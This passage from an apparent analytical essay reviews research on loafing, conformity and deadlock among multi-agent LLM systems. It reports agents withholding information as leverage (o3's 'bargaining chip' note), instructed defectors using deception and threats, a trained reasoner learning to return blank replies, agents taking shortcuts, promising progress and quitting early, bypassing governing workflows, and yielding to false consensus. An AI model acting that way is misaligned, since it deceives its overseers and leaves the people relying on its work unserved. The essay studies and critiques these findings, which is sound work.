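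Bad task assignment can also leave an agent idle. If an orchestrator gives agent E only repairs that depend on A's unfinished change, E will do nothing, and instructions to try harder won't help. Someone can identify this case by checking the log to see whether E had any task it could have started.

Duplicate work is different again, and sometimes worth paying for. A second agent that solves a problem independently adds nothing when the first is right, but may reveal the mistake when the first is wrong. How much a duplicate is worth depends on how closely the agents' answers agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, convert $N$ agents with average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

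$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Thirty copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were worth about 1.2 independent agents when they debated hard multiple-choice questions. Despite the paper's title, this is poor evidence of loafing, because the copies' answers already had a correlation of about 0.97 before they read each other's. Copies of one model tend to answer alike. Mixing models from different families raised the limit on how many independent agents a group could be worth, but changing how the agents communicated didn't.

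### Effort without fatigue

Loafing spares a person fatigue, but models don't tire, so one option is to measure their effort by the resources they use. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) treats effort as the tokens, calls to outside services and processing time that an agent uses on shared objectives, including on checking other agents' work. A free-riding agent uses as little of these as possible and relies on what the others produce.

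These quantities are easy to read off a log, but agent E in the repository shows how misleading they can be. E's chatty posts may use as many tokens as a real repair, and each file it opens is a tool call. Two other measures seem closer to what people mean by effort:

- **Checks made.** Did the agent run the failing test again before marking it as fixed? An experimenter can also plant an error and see whether the agent's check finds it, since an agent can run a check that could never fail.
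- **Difficulty of the tasks chosen.** The experimenter first records how often a single agent fails at each task, and then looks at which tasks each member of the group claims.

Neither measure is enough to show loafing, because an agent may also skip checks when it works alone. A comparison with solo work is still necessary.

An agent might save effort because it has a token budget or has been told to be brief. Training might also have made it more likely to do less work, even when nothing in the current task rewards that.

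### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that could help each other for free, without changing their own earnings. Ten agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and each task required four pieces. An agent could ask the holders for pieces it lacked, send copies of those it had, and submit finished tasks. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

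The experiment then separated unwillingness from inability much as the imaginary groups had separated effort from coordination. In one condition, software sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their finished tasks. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The results below are percentages of the simple program's output:

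| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the task but withhold information. The evidence is good for o3, which wrote private notes before acting. It explicitly discussed withholding or leverage in 39% of them, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

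The conclusion looks doubtful for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, which an unwilling agent would be unlikely to do. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. One possible explanation is that the software sent far more requests than the agents would have, and o3-mini handled the larger volume badly. If so, the middle column partly measures competence.

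Withholding saved o3 no effort, so even this case isn't loafing in the ordinary sense. The o3 groups exchanged 29 messages per completed task, compared with about 3 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and completed about a fifth as many tasks. If effort were measured by message count, o3 would have ranked as the harder worker.

The effects of the remedies also match the diagnosis only roughly. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output by 191%. But spelling out the best policy, including "send information to agents who requested it", also raised it by 83%. The same instruction doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, which was supposedly unwilling rather than confused.

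Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most models, though it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) reports a related pattern across six games: more information about the other agents was associated with lower group welfare in games prone to free-riding or congestion, but not in games where individual and group interests broadly agreed. This needn't contradict the finding that people loaf less when experimenters can identify their output, because showing each member's contribution to an evaluator is different from showing it to the other members, who may then compete with each other.

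Language models also have no general tendency to withhold help. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with separate objectives often did each other favours without any incentive. Some of these favours bypassed the workflow that was supposed to govern the agents' actions and harmed teams that weren't present.

### One greedy member and a shared resource

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage a single selfish member can do to a group. Each group had four agents that drew on a shared resource, such as a fish stock, for up to 12 rounds. In each round the agents negotiated and then took what they wanted. If they took too much, the resource ran out and the run ended.

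One agent had instructions to behave uncooperatively in one of six ways: greed, deceptive promises, threats, punishment, grabbing early or panic buying. A separate model wrote a round-by-round plan for this agent and revised it as the conversation went on. One greedy plan was to take 25 units in each of the first five rounds and the remainder over the next two, for an expected total of 145. An agent in the best cooperative groups took 120 units over all 12 rounds, so the plan would have given the greedy agent 25 more units but left the group with nothing.

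The table gives the share of runs that collapsed before round 12 and the average number of rounds the resource lasted. The right-hand columns show averages over all six kinds of behavior.

| Model | All cooperative: collapsed | Rounds | One uncooperative: collapsed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 12.0 | 80% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 12.0 | 100% | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20% | 10.0 | 100% | 3.5 |
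| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 8.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 67% | 6.7 | 80% | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models fit the contrast in the paper's abstract, where groups are perfectly stable when every agent cooperates and collapse rapidly after one defects. Groups of Mistral-7B agents emptied the resource in the first round whether or not they had an uncooperative member.

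The averages also hide large differences between behaviors. Greed and early grabbing emptied the resource fastest. Deceptive agents took longer, and an agent that punished others did the least damage because it became destructive only after someone else had taken too much. In the March 2026 edition, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defenses built on language models detected some of the behaviors but largely missed others.

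Since the defector was following instructions, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents free-ride of their own accord. The cooperative runs come closer, because no agent in them was told to be greedy. In the Llama-3.3-70B groups, 34% of the agents' withdrawals in these runs still exceeded the sustainable amount. This could be free-riding, but the agents could equally have miscalculated how much the group could sustainably take.

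### Accounts from long-running projects

Outside the laboratory, the evidence shows only what agents did in a group, because no one ran the same agents alone for comparison.

In Cursor's early design, agents of equal status shared a task file and used locks to control access to it. According to Lin, agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. The low output came from contention for locks, not loafing. Cursor then removed the locks and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it.

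The next problem looks much more like loafing. Agents made small, safe changes instead of taking responsibility for the hard problems, so they stayed busy without making much progress. This would have shown up in the difficulty of the tasks they chose, but not in the number of edits they made. Things improved when the agents were later split into planners and workers, with a separate agent deciding at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

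The small changes could have other causes, though. Lin also writes that Claude Opus 4.5 tends to stop early and take shortcuts on very long tasks, while GPT-5.2 keeps its focus better. If an agent also takes shortcuts when it works alone, the group didn't cause them. The rule for rejecting changes may also have made small changes sensible, if it applied to the code as well as the task file, because a large change takes longer to prepare and another agent is more likely to alter the file in the meantime. Cursor's account, published in January 2026, describes the company's own product, so it is useful as a report of the symptoms but weak evidence about their cause.

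Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a series of short sessions with technical faults, repeatedly promised to make progress, and then quit 80 minutes before the end. Only repeated nudges got it working again, and the Village eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Some agents also stopped after another agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day. These agents were reacting to the group, whereas Sonnet 4.5 might have quit early even if it had been working alone.

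The Village agents could also work hard on the wrong thing. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, they put more effort into proving that their campaign was trustworthy than into finding donors, so they would have seemed very industrious to anyone who looked only at their output. Kozobarich notes that outreach was harder for them, partly because they had rules against contacting strangers.

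### A planner and a reasoner with one reward

The best evidence that working in a group can make an agent lazy comes from training. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an existing method in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner is supposed to carry out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions.

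After training, the reasoner often returned blank replies or copied what the planner had written. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the second E, and calculated $7!/2! = 2520$. The reasoner returned a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2520 as the answer. The correct answer is $7!/(2!\,2!) = 1260$, and the reasoner might have caught the error if it had counted the letters.

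The way training assigns credit explains why it would produce this. For each question, the program generates a group of attempts and scores their final answers. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if the attempt scores above the group's average (a positive "advantage") and less likely if it scores below (a negative advantage). ReMA gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, no matter which agent did the useful work.

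ReMA then divides by the number of turns, $T$, to stop long attempts from dominating the training. The contribution of turn $t$ in attempt $\tau$ is therefore

$$g_t(\tau) = \frac{1}{T(\tau)}\,Z_t(\tau),$$

where $Z_t$ is the update before the division. Take a short attempt S and a long attempt L that begin identically and earn the same reward. If $\kappa$ is the size of $Z_t$ in the long attempt relative to the short one, then

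$$\frac{\lVert g_t(S)\rVert}{\lVert g_t(L)\rVert} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

Suppose both attempts succeed, one in two turns and the other in four, with $\kappa = 1$. Each turn in the shorter attempt then gets twice as much reinforcement. An attempt tends to take fewer turns when the planner does everything itself and the reasoner returns blanks, and Zhang and colleagues found that lazy attempts took fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. Training therefore strengthens lazy successes more than cooperative ones.

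In Zhang and colleagues' formula, dividing by a smaller $T$ makes the update larger whatever its sign, so a short failure gets a larger penalty than a long one. They claim the opposite, that the shorter of two failed attempts gets the smaller penalty and is therefore favoured. By their formula, the bias should favour short successes and long failures, and its overall effect depends on how often lazy attempts succeed. The division by $T$ is also unlikely to be the only cause of laziness. Since every turn shares the same credit, training reinforces a blank reply whenever the planner solves the problem alone.

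### Measuring and rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by how much each step affected the next one. They blocked the model's attention to one step, so that it produced the next as if that step weren't there, and compared its predictions with the unblocked ones. If the predictions hardly changed, the step had little causal influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

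The paper also links laziness to a fall in accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. But this is a difference of three problems, which could easily be due to chance. Instructing the reasoner not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, only six problems more than the trained pair had solved. The evidence that the reasoner lost influence is much stronger than the evidence that this loss made the answers worse.

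Their remedy, called Dr. MAMR, changes the training in three ways. It drops the division by $T$. It also adds a reward for causal influence, using a version of the measure that is cheap enough to compute during training. For a step $s$ with earlier history $h$, the natural definition is

$$\Delta(s) = \log p(\text{next step} \mid h, s) - \log p(\text{next step} \mid h),$$

averaged over steps with nearly the same meaning in other attempts, so that one odd phrasing doesn't decide the result. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign. Taken literally, its formula would reward steps that the next step didn't depend on, so this is probably a misprint.) The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. The program rewards a restart if ignoring those replies makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

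The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model:

| Model size (parameters) | Single trained agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

So the original pair did worse than a single agent, but the repaired pair did better. At the largest size, though, the single agent was still slightly ahead on the two easiest sets. These figures also don't account for computation, and Dr. MAMR's agents exchange more turns than ReMA's.

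When Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell on all four problem sets they checked. On OlympiadBench, for example, it dropped from 52.3% to 47.9% when they restored the division by $T$, to 45.3% without the influence reward and to 50.6% without restarts. They also tried a more obvious remedy, having a separate model score every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to produce turns that scored well rather than turns that helped.

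This is good evidence that joint training with a shared reward can produce an idle member. It is less clear how far the result extends to groups like Cursor's, whose developers assign roles to ready-made models through instructions. In ReMA, one small model learned to be lazy in one role. The planner and reasoner share weights, so it makes little sense to think of one as exploiting the other.

### Who contributed what

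Causal influence is one of several ways to measure a member's contribution. A simpler one is **leave-one-out**: remove the agent, run the task again and see how much the result changes. Say that agents A and B each succeed at 60% of tasks alone and also at 60% together. If $v$ is the success rate of a group, A's leave-one-out score is

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\}) = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0,$$

and B's is the same. The scores add up to zero even though the pair completes 60% of its tasks. Someone who took them as proof that both agents were useless and removed both would be left with nothing.

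The **Shapley value**, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival, and average over all possible orders. If A joins first it adds 0.6, and if it joins second it adds nothing, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.3.$$

B also gets 0.3, and the two values add up to the group's 0.6. Computing these values requires testing every possible subgroup, with enough runs of each to get a reliable success rate. Five agents have 31 subgroups, and twenty have over a million.

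But a Shapley value of 0.3 doesn't mean that B did half of the work. Compare four versions of B, with A succeeding 60% of the time alone in each:

| What B does | $v(\{B\})$ | $v(\{A,B\})$ | Leave-one-out for B | Shapley value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard but solves the same tasks as A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Works when alone, and does nothing when A is there | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
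| Can't do the task at all | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Can't do the task, and misleads A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The first two rows are identical, although B duplicates A's work in one and loafs in the other. No formula based only on success rates can distinguish the two cases. The Shapley value credits the loafer for work it would have done if A hadn't been there. Unlike leave-one-out, it does distinguish a replaceable agent from an incapable one. Leave-one-out is still the right measure of whether the present group could manage without B.

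Causal influence is calculated from what B actually wrote in the group, so it can expose blank replies. But a low score may also mean that B repeated something useful that A had already worked out, or that B checked A's work carefully and found nothing to change. A high score may mean that B misled everyone. D's false note about the time-zone test, for example, had a great deal of influence. The measure used in training also covers only influence on the next step, so it can miss a remark that becomes important much later.

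Loafing means making less effort in a group than alone, and none of these measures compares the two. In the repository, an experimenter could give agent E eight of the forty failing tests, once with a note that four other agents are working on the rest and once without it, and count how many of its repairs E tests in each run. E is loafing if it repairs the code only when the note is absent. If it only corrects comments in both runs, the presence of other agents doesn't explain its low effort.

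## Agents that adopt their peers' answer instead of working it out

An agent can also avoid work by repeating its peers' answers. This is harder to notice than agent E's corrected comments, because the agent still gives an answer, often a correct one.

### Loafing, conformity and persuasion

Suppose that B, D and E have all posted that the time-zone test is faulty. C now has to decide whether to repair the code or skip the test, and it skips the test. The log could show any of these histories:

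- C read the posts and never looked at the test.
- C ran the test and traced the failure to a real bug, but then wrote that the test was faulty, as the others had.
- B had posted a log line that pointed to a wrong clock setting on the test machine. C checked the log, found the line and changed its mind.

C is loafing if it skips an investigation it would have done alone. If it drops a correct diagnosis for the group's answer, it is showing **conformity**, which means giving the same answer as its peers although its own evidence or reasoning supports a different one. C is doing neither if it changes its mind after checking B's evidence, even if the log line later turns out to be misleading, because the message channel exists to let agents use each other's evidence.

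The remedies also differ. Telling C to investigate before it reads the channel would help if C is loafing, but not if C is conforming, because then it has already investigated. And C should remain open to persuasion by good evidence. An experiment that only counts how often agents end up with their peers' wrong answer doesn't show which remedy the group needs.

### Auditors that exist only in the prompt

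*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* takes its name from the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have newer successors. The agent had to find an identifier in a system log by linking three facts, e.g. a login session to a token and that token to a signature. The log also contained about 500 tokens of irrelevant entries. Every prompt began with a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess.

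Each prompt also contained background text from one of three test sets: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software repairs) or MultiChallenge (long conversations). The agents didn't have to solve the original tasks, so a score "on SWE-bench" here doesn't measure how well they repair software.

The prompt then stated that zero, one, two, three or five named models would audit the agent's answer and correct its mistakes, although none of the auditors existed. When there were two or more, it added that they had all already agreed on the wrong identifier. Combining 300 texts, 25 line-ups of auditors and three models gave 22,500 runs. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right identifier and didn't settle on the wrong one.

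| Model | Background text | No auditors | One auditor, no opinion given | Two, agreed on the wrong answer | Five, agreed on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| | MultiChallenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
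| | MultiChallenge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | MultiChallenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of runs with two auditors and a SWE-bench text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it once in 7,500 runs. So yielding to a declared consensus is a weakness of some language models, not all.

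As a control, the experiment included runs with the wrong identifier in the prompt but no auditors, and the models adopted it in at most 2% of those runs. The models therefore changed their answers because of the claim that others had agreed on the identifier.

The paper calls the rate at which agents adopt the wrong identifier the "loafing rate", but its results with one auditor are evidence against loafing. If models got careless because someone else would check their work, even a single auditor should lower their accuracy. In eight of the nine combinations of model and text, adding one changed accuracy by at most 0.04.

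The exception is GPT-5.4, whose accuracy with the MultiChallenge conversations fell from 0.98 to 0.25. It adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those runs, so in about two thirds of them it gave neither identifier. Only this result might be loafing in the strict sense. But the mention of an auditor may also have changed how GPT-5.4 interpreted its task, so that it replied to the background conversation instead of doing the lookup.

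When the number of auditors rose from one to two, the prompt also included a false consensus for the first time. The paper did not test one auditor that endorsed the wrong answer, or two that had no opinion. It defines an "interaction depth limit", the number of peers at which an agent's independence falls below one half, and puts it at about two for GPT-5.4. But because the false consensus first appears at two auditors, a single auditor endorsing the wrong identifier might have had the same effect.

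The same problem affects the paper's practical warning that a review stage lowers accuracy more with three or five reviewers than with one, because real reviewers don't normally start by agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Had GPT-5.4 found the right answer?

The paper claims that GPT-5.4 often works out the right identifier but reports the wrong one to please the auditors, which would be conformity. The evidence comes from the SWE-bench texts, where a model from another company scored the agent's written reasoning from 1 (cited none of the three facts) to 5 (cited all of them). The scoring model wasn't told how many auditors the prompt had announced. With two auditors, the average score was 3.40, which the paper divides by 5 to get a valid-reasoning measure of 0.68, while accuracy was only 0.23.

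It would be easy to misread this as saying that 68% of the runs contained valid reasoning. The figure is an average score, and an agent that cites no facts at all still gets $1/5 = 0.2$. If "no facts" counts as 0 and "all facts" as 1, the score becomes

$$\frac{3.40 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.60.$$

The runs with a correct answer can't have scored above 5, so the wrong runs must have averaged at least

$$\frac{3.40 - 0.23 \times 5}{0.77} \approx 2.9,$$

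which is about halfway up the scale. GPT-5.4 therefore did gather evidence in many of the runs that it got wrong. But half of the chain isn't enough to find the identifier. An average of 2.9 could mean that half of the wrong runs contained the whole derivation and the others none of it. It could equally mean that the agent usually stopped halfway and took the auditors' answer, which is closer to loafing than to conformity.

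Another of the judge's scores makes me-too conformity look less likely to be the whole explanation. The judge rated whether the agent noticed that the wrong identifier contradicted the log, and the average fell from 4.84 without auditors to 1.63 with two, where 1 means the agent missed the contradiction entirely. An agent that had derived the right identifier would easily have seen the contradiction. It might have kept quiet about it, but a simpler explanation for the low score is that agents didn't finish the derivation.

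It would help much more to count the runs that have the right identifier in the reasoning and the wrong one in the conclusion. This would be easy, since the accuracy check already searches for the right identifier, but the published tables don't include this count.

With the GAIA texts, the written reasoning can't show whether an agent worked out its answer or adopted its peers'. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.07 for cited facts even without auditors, when all of its answers were correct. It evidently did the lookup without writing it down, and the paper accepts that a missing derivation doesn't prove copying in such cases.

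### The decay law and the order of names

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* also proposes a formula, the "sovereignty decay law", for how an agent's independence shrinks as social pressure grows:

$$S = S_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\gamma}\,L\right), \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\alpha_i\,\kappa_i.$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the agent sticks to its own reasoning, $S_0$ is its value without peers, $H$ is the difficulty of the task and $\gamma$ is the model's resistance. The pressure $L$ is a sum over the $n$ auditors, where $w_i$ depends on auditor $i$'s place in the list, $\alpha_i$ on its authority and $\kappa_i$ on whether it comes from the same model family as the agent.

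The exponential form follows from assuming that each extra unit of pressure removes the same fraction of the remaining independence. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't favor this form over others, and they haven't fitted the weights. The law's consequences can still be tested, and it does badly on those tests.

Take the simplest version, in which every auditor has the same weight. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the MultiChallenge texts fell from 0.98 to 0.09 with two auditors, so each auditor multiplies it by $\sqrt{0.09/0.98} \approx 0.30$. Five auditors should then leave

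$$0.98 \times \left(\frac{0.09}{0.98}\right)^{5/2} \approx 0.003.$$

The observed value was 0.08, almost the same as with two auditors. The curve would flatten like this if the model gave later auditors hardly any weight. But the paper's proof that every model eventually gives in assumes that each added auditor exerts at least a fixed minimum of pressure, which would force accuracy to keep falling.

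Unequal weights can't explain a rise in accuracy, either. The paper notes that its line-ups differ in composition as well as size, so the averages for two, three and five auditors aren't a clean test of the law. But its detailed tables allow some like-for-like comparisons. On the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.35 when the prompt named three Claude auditors and 0.47 when it named five. Under the formula, adding two Claude auditors can only increase the pressure. Each score comes from 100 runs, so the difference may be chance. Across all texts, though, going from three to five identical auditors raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini about as often as it lowered it.

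Task difficulty also has the opposite effect to the one the law predicts. The paper ranks the MultiChallenge texts as the least demanding and GAIA as the most, so GPT-5.4 should have been most independent with MultiChallenge. With two auditors, its accuracy was 0.09 with MultiChallenge, 0.23 with SWE-bench and 0.43 with GAIA. The paper lets the family factor $\kappa$ vary between sets of texts, which could account for the discrepancy, but if $\kappa$ can vary this way, these data can hardly contradict the law.

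The evidence that the order of names matters is better. With the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 0.61 when it listed GPT before Claude. This difference remains significant after correcting for 18 such comparisons. Being listed first had almost no effect by itself, since moving an auditor from first to second place among three changed accuracy by 0.007 on average. Prompts that began with Claude lowered accuracy by 0.115, while those that began with Gemini or GPT raised it by 0.088 and 0.047 respectively. The paper concludes that models treat Claude as an authority. If the researchers decided to split the results by name after seeing them, the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

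### Peers that give reasons

The imaginary auditors gave no reasons, so GPT-5.4 could not have been persuaded by their arguments. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested peers that do give reasons in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A deciding agent read answers from five other agents, each with a short justification, and then gave its own answer. Between zero and five of these peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, and most versions of the instructions explicitly allowed invented or misleading support. The other peers tried to answer correctly.

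The questions came from several test sets. MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions with ten options. BBQ tests for social bias, and its questions come in two versions. The passage states the answer in one version but not in the other, where the right answer is "unknown". The table gives accuracy in percent. The two BBQ columns for GPT-4o and the one for o4-mini, a reasoning model, cover questions about race and ethnicity.

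| Wrong peers out of five | GPT-4o, science exam | GPT-4o, answer unknown | GPT-4o, answer stated | o4-mini, answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 51.6 | 71.7 |

One or two wrong peers did little harm, but accuracy dropped once wrong peers formed a majority. Ko and colleagues compare this to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong.

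The deciding agents did not always follow the majority. When three of five peers backed the same wrong option, GPT-4o still got 79% to 88% of the BBQ questions right, though a majority vote would have got them all wrong. A single honest peer could also raise accuracy a lot. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, scored 0.7% on the "unknown" questions about race when all five peers were wrong, but 46.5% when one of them was right.

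The drop is hard to interpret as conformity because the instructions asked for some deference, telling the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". They also told it not to explain its reasoning. An ordinary model such as GPT-4o works a problem out by writing, so it had little chance to reason, which may explain its wrong answers on the science questions. The BBQ questions whose passages state the answer are better evidence of conformity, since the agent only had to read the passage.

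Invented evidence also makes it harder to distinguish conformity from persuasion. An agent misled by a fabricated source has been deceived, which is a different failure from going along with the majority. The same problem affects the finding that long arguments do more harm. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on BBQ questions with a stated answer when a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Ko and colleagues attribute this to verbosity, but three paragraphs can also contain more false claims.

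In a follow-up, the researchers asked the deciding agent to explain its answer. In one published example, Qwen2.5 14B had a passage that contained the correct answer but sided with three wrong peers and gave the majority as its reason. If that explanation is accurate, this is a clear case of conformity, but it is only one example.

### What changes when agents really talk

In both experiments, the deciding agent reads its peers' views once and can't reply, so there is no discussion. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* defends this on the grounds that a live peer's message also reaches the agent as text in its context. That is true of any one message, but a conversation differs in other ways, some of which make the agent more likely to adopt its peers' answer and others less likely.

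Discussion can increase the pressure to conform, because a dissenting agent hears the majority view again in every round and each peer that gives in makes the majority larger. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups whose members broadcast their views over repeated rounds while a moderator drew a conclusion. The majority still swayed the outcome when the moderator started with the opposite view, and it could override a minority of experts.

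Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents defer to authority. They kept the agents' roles and objectives fixed and changed only features of the interaction, such as a cue that one agent had higher status. Given this cue, later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the supposed authority's position, though nobody had told them to defer. The final decision alone doesn't show whether an agent had been persuaded, had conformed or had never assessed the plan.

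Discussion can also reduce the pressure to conform, because the agent can ask for evidence and its objection may persuade a peer. Real peers are also seldom unanimous, and the Gemma results suggest how much one dissenter can matter. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, agents switched answers less often in a discussion than after seeing a tally of votes. Tests that declare a consensus may therefore overstate the effect of a single exchange, yet still understate the effect of many rounds.

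The most important difference is probably that live peers are sometimes right. In the experiment with imaginary auditors, the consensus was always wrong, so an agent that ignored its peers completely would get a perfect score for independence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result doesn't show whether it would have accepted a correct objection. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, listening to peers could help as well as harm. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 46.8% on the science questions. It scored 53.8% after reading five honest peers' responses, and still scored 47.8% when two of the five were dishonest.

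### When following the majority makes sense

Whether an agent should give way depends on how reliable it is, how reliable its peers are and whether the peers' mistakes are independent. Take a question with two possible answers. The agent's own answer is right with probability $r$ and each peer's with probability $q$, and all of them err independently. If $k$ peers unanimously contradict the agent, the odds that the peers are right are

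$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k} \Big/ \; \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

An agent with $r = 0.9$ has odds of 9 to 1 in its own favour. A single disagreeing peer with $q = 0.7$ contributes a factor of 2.3 against it. Two such peers contribute 5.4, so the agent should keep its answer, but three contribute 12.7, so it should switch. With five, the factor is 69, and the peers have an 88% chance of being right. An agent should therefore sometimes yield to less reliable peers.

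The calculation changes if the peers share a source of error. They may be copies of one model that misread the question in the same way, or they may all have read the same note. Suppose that with probability $c$ all $k$ peers repeat a single answer, and otherwise they answer independently. Their agreement then contributes the factor

$$\frac{c\,q + (1-c)\,q^{k}}{c\,(1-q) + (1-c)\,(1-q)^{k}}.$$

For five peers with $q = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, this is 2.9 instead of 69. A 50% chance of a common source makes the five peers little better as evidence than one. There is now only a 24% chance that they are right, so the agent should keep its own answer. Adding more peers doesn't help, because a common source becomes more likely as the number of identical answers grows.

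In the repository, all three replies to A about the time-zone test relied on D's note, so $c = 1$ and A has received one opinion three times. In a measured example of the same effect, thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. An agent that disagrees with copies of itself has most likely seen something different, so it would do better to compare sources than to count votes.

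By this standard, agents should give less weight to agreement within one model family, particularly their own. The results with imaginary auditors are mixed. With the GAIA texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64 against five Gemini auditors, 0.80 against five GPT auditors and 0.87 against a mixture of the three families, so it was most easily swayed by its own family, whose agreement should have counted least. GPT-5.4 was also swayed more by its own family with the SWE-bench texts (0.29 against five GPT auditors, 0.47 against five Claude auditors), but less with the GAIA texts (0.62 and 0.43).

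Ko and colleagues also suspected that models are more easily persuaded by peers from their own family. On exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to 22.6% with three wrong Qwen2.5 14B peers and to 25.2% with three wrong GPT-4o peers, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. On BBQ, the GPT-4o peers lowered accuracy slightly more.

The formula also makes GPT-5.4's deference to the imaginary auditors look more reasonable. Suppose the model reads such a log correctly 99% of the time, which gives odds of 99 to 1 in favor of its own reading. Two independent auditors that are each right 95% of the time contribute a factor of $19^2 = 361$ against that reading, so on these numbers the model should believe the auditors. But the log was still in its context, so it could easily have checked the three facts again, and the auditors had offered no evidence that would explain those facts away.

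## Deadlock: agents that wait for each other

In the repository, A had locked `parser.py` and needed `schema.py`, while B had locked `schema.py` and needed `parser.py`. Operating system designers have dealt with this situation for decades. Their standard analysis, covered in UCSB's *CS170 Lecture notes*, gives four conditions for deadlock. All four must hold at once, so removing any one prevents deadlock.

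- **Exclusive use.** Only one agent at a time may edit each file. If A and B could each edit a private copy and merge the copies later, neither would have to wait.
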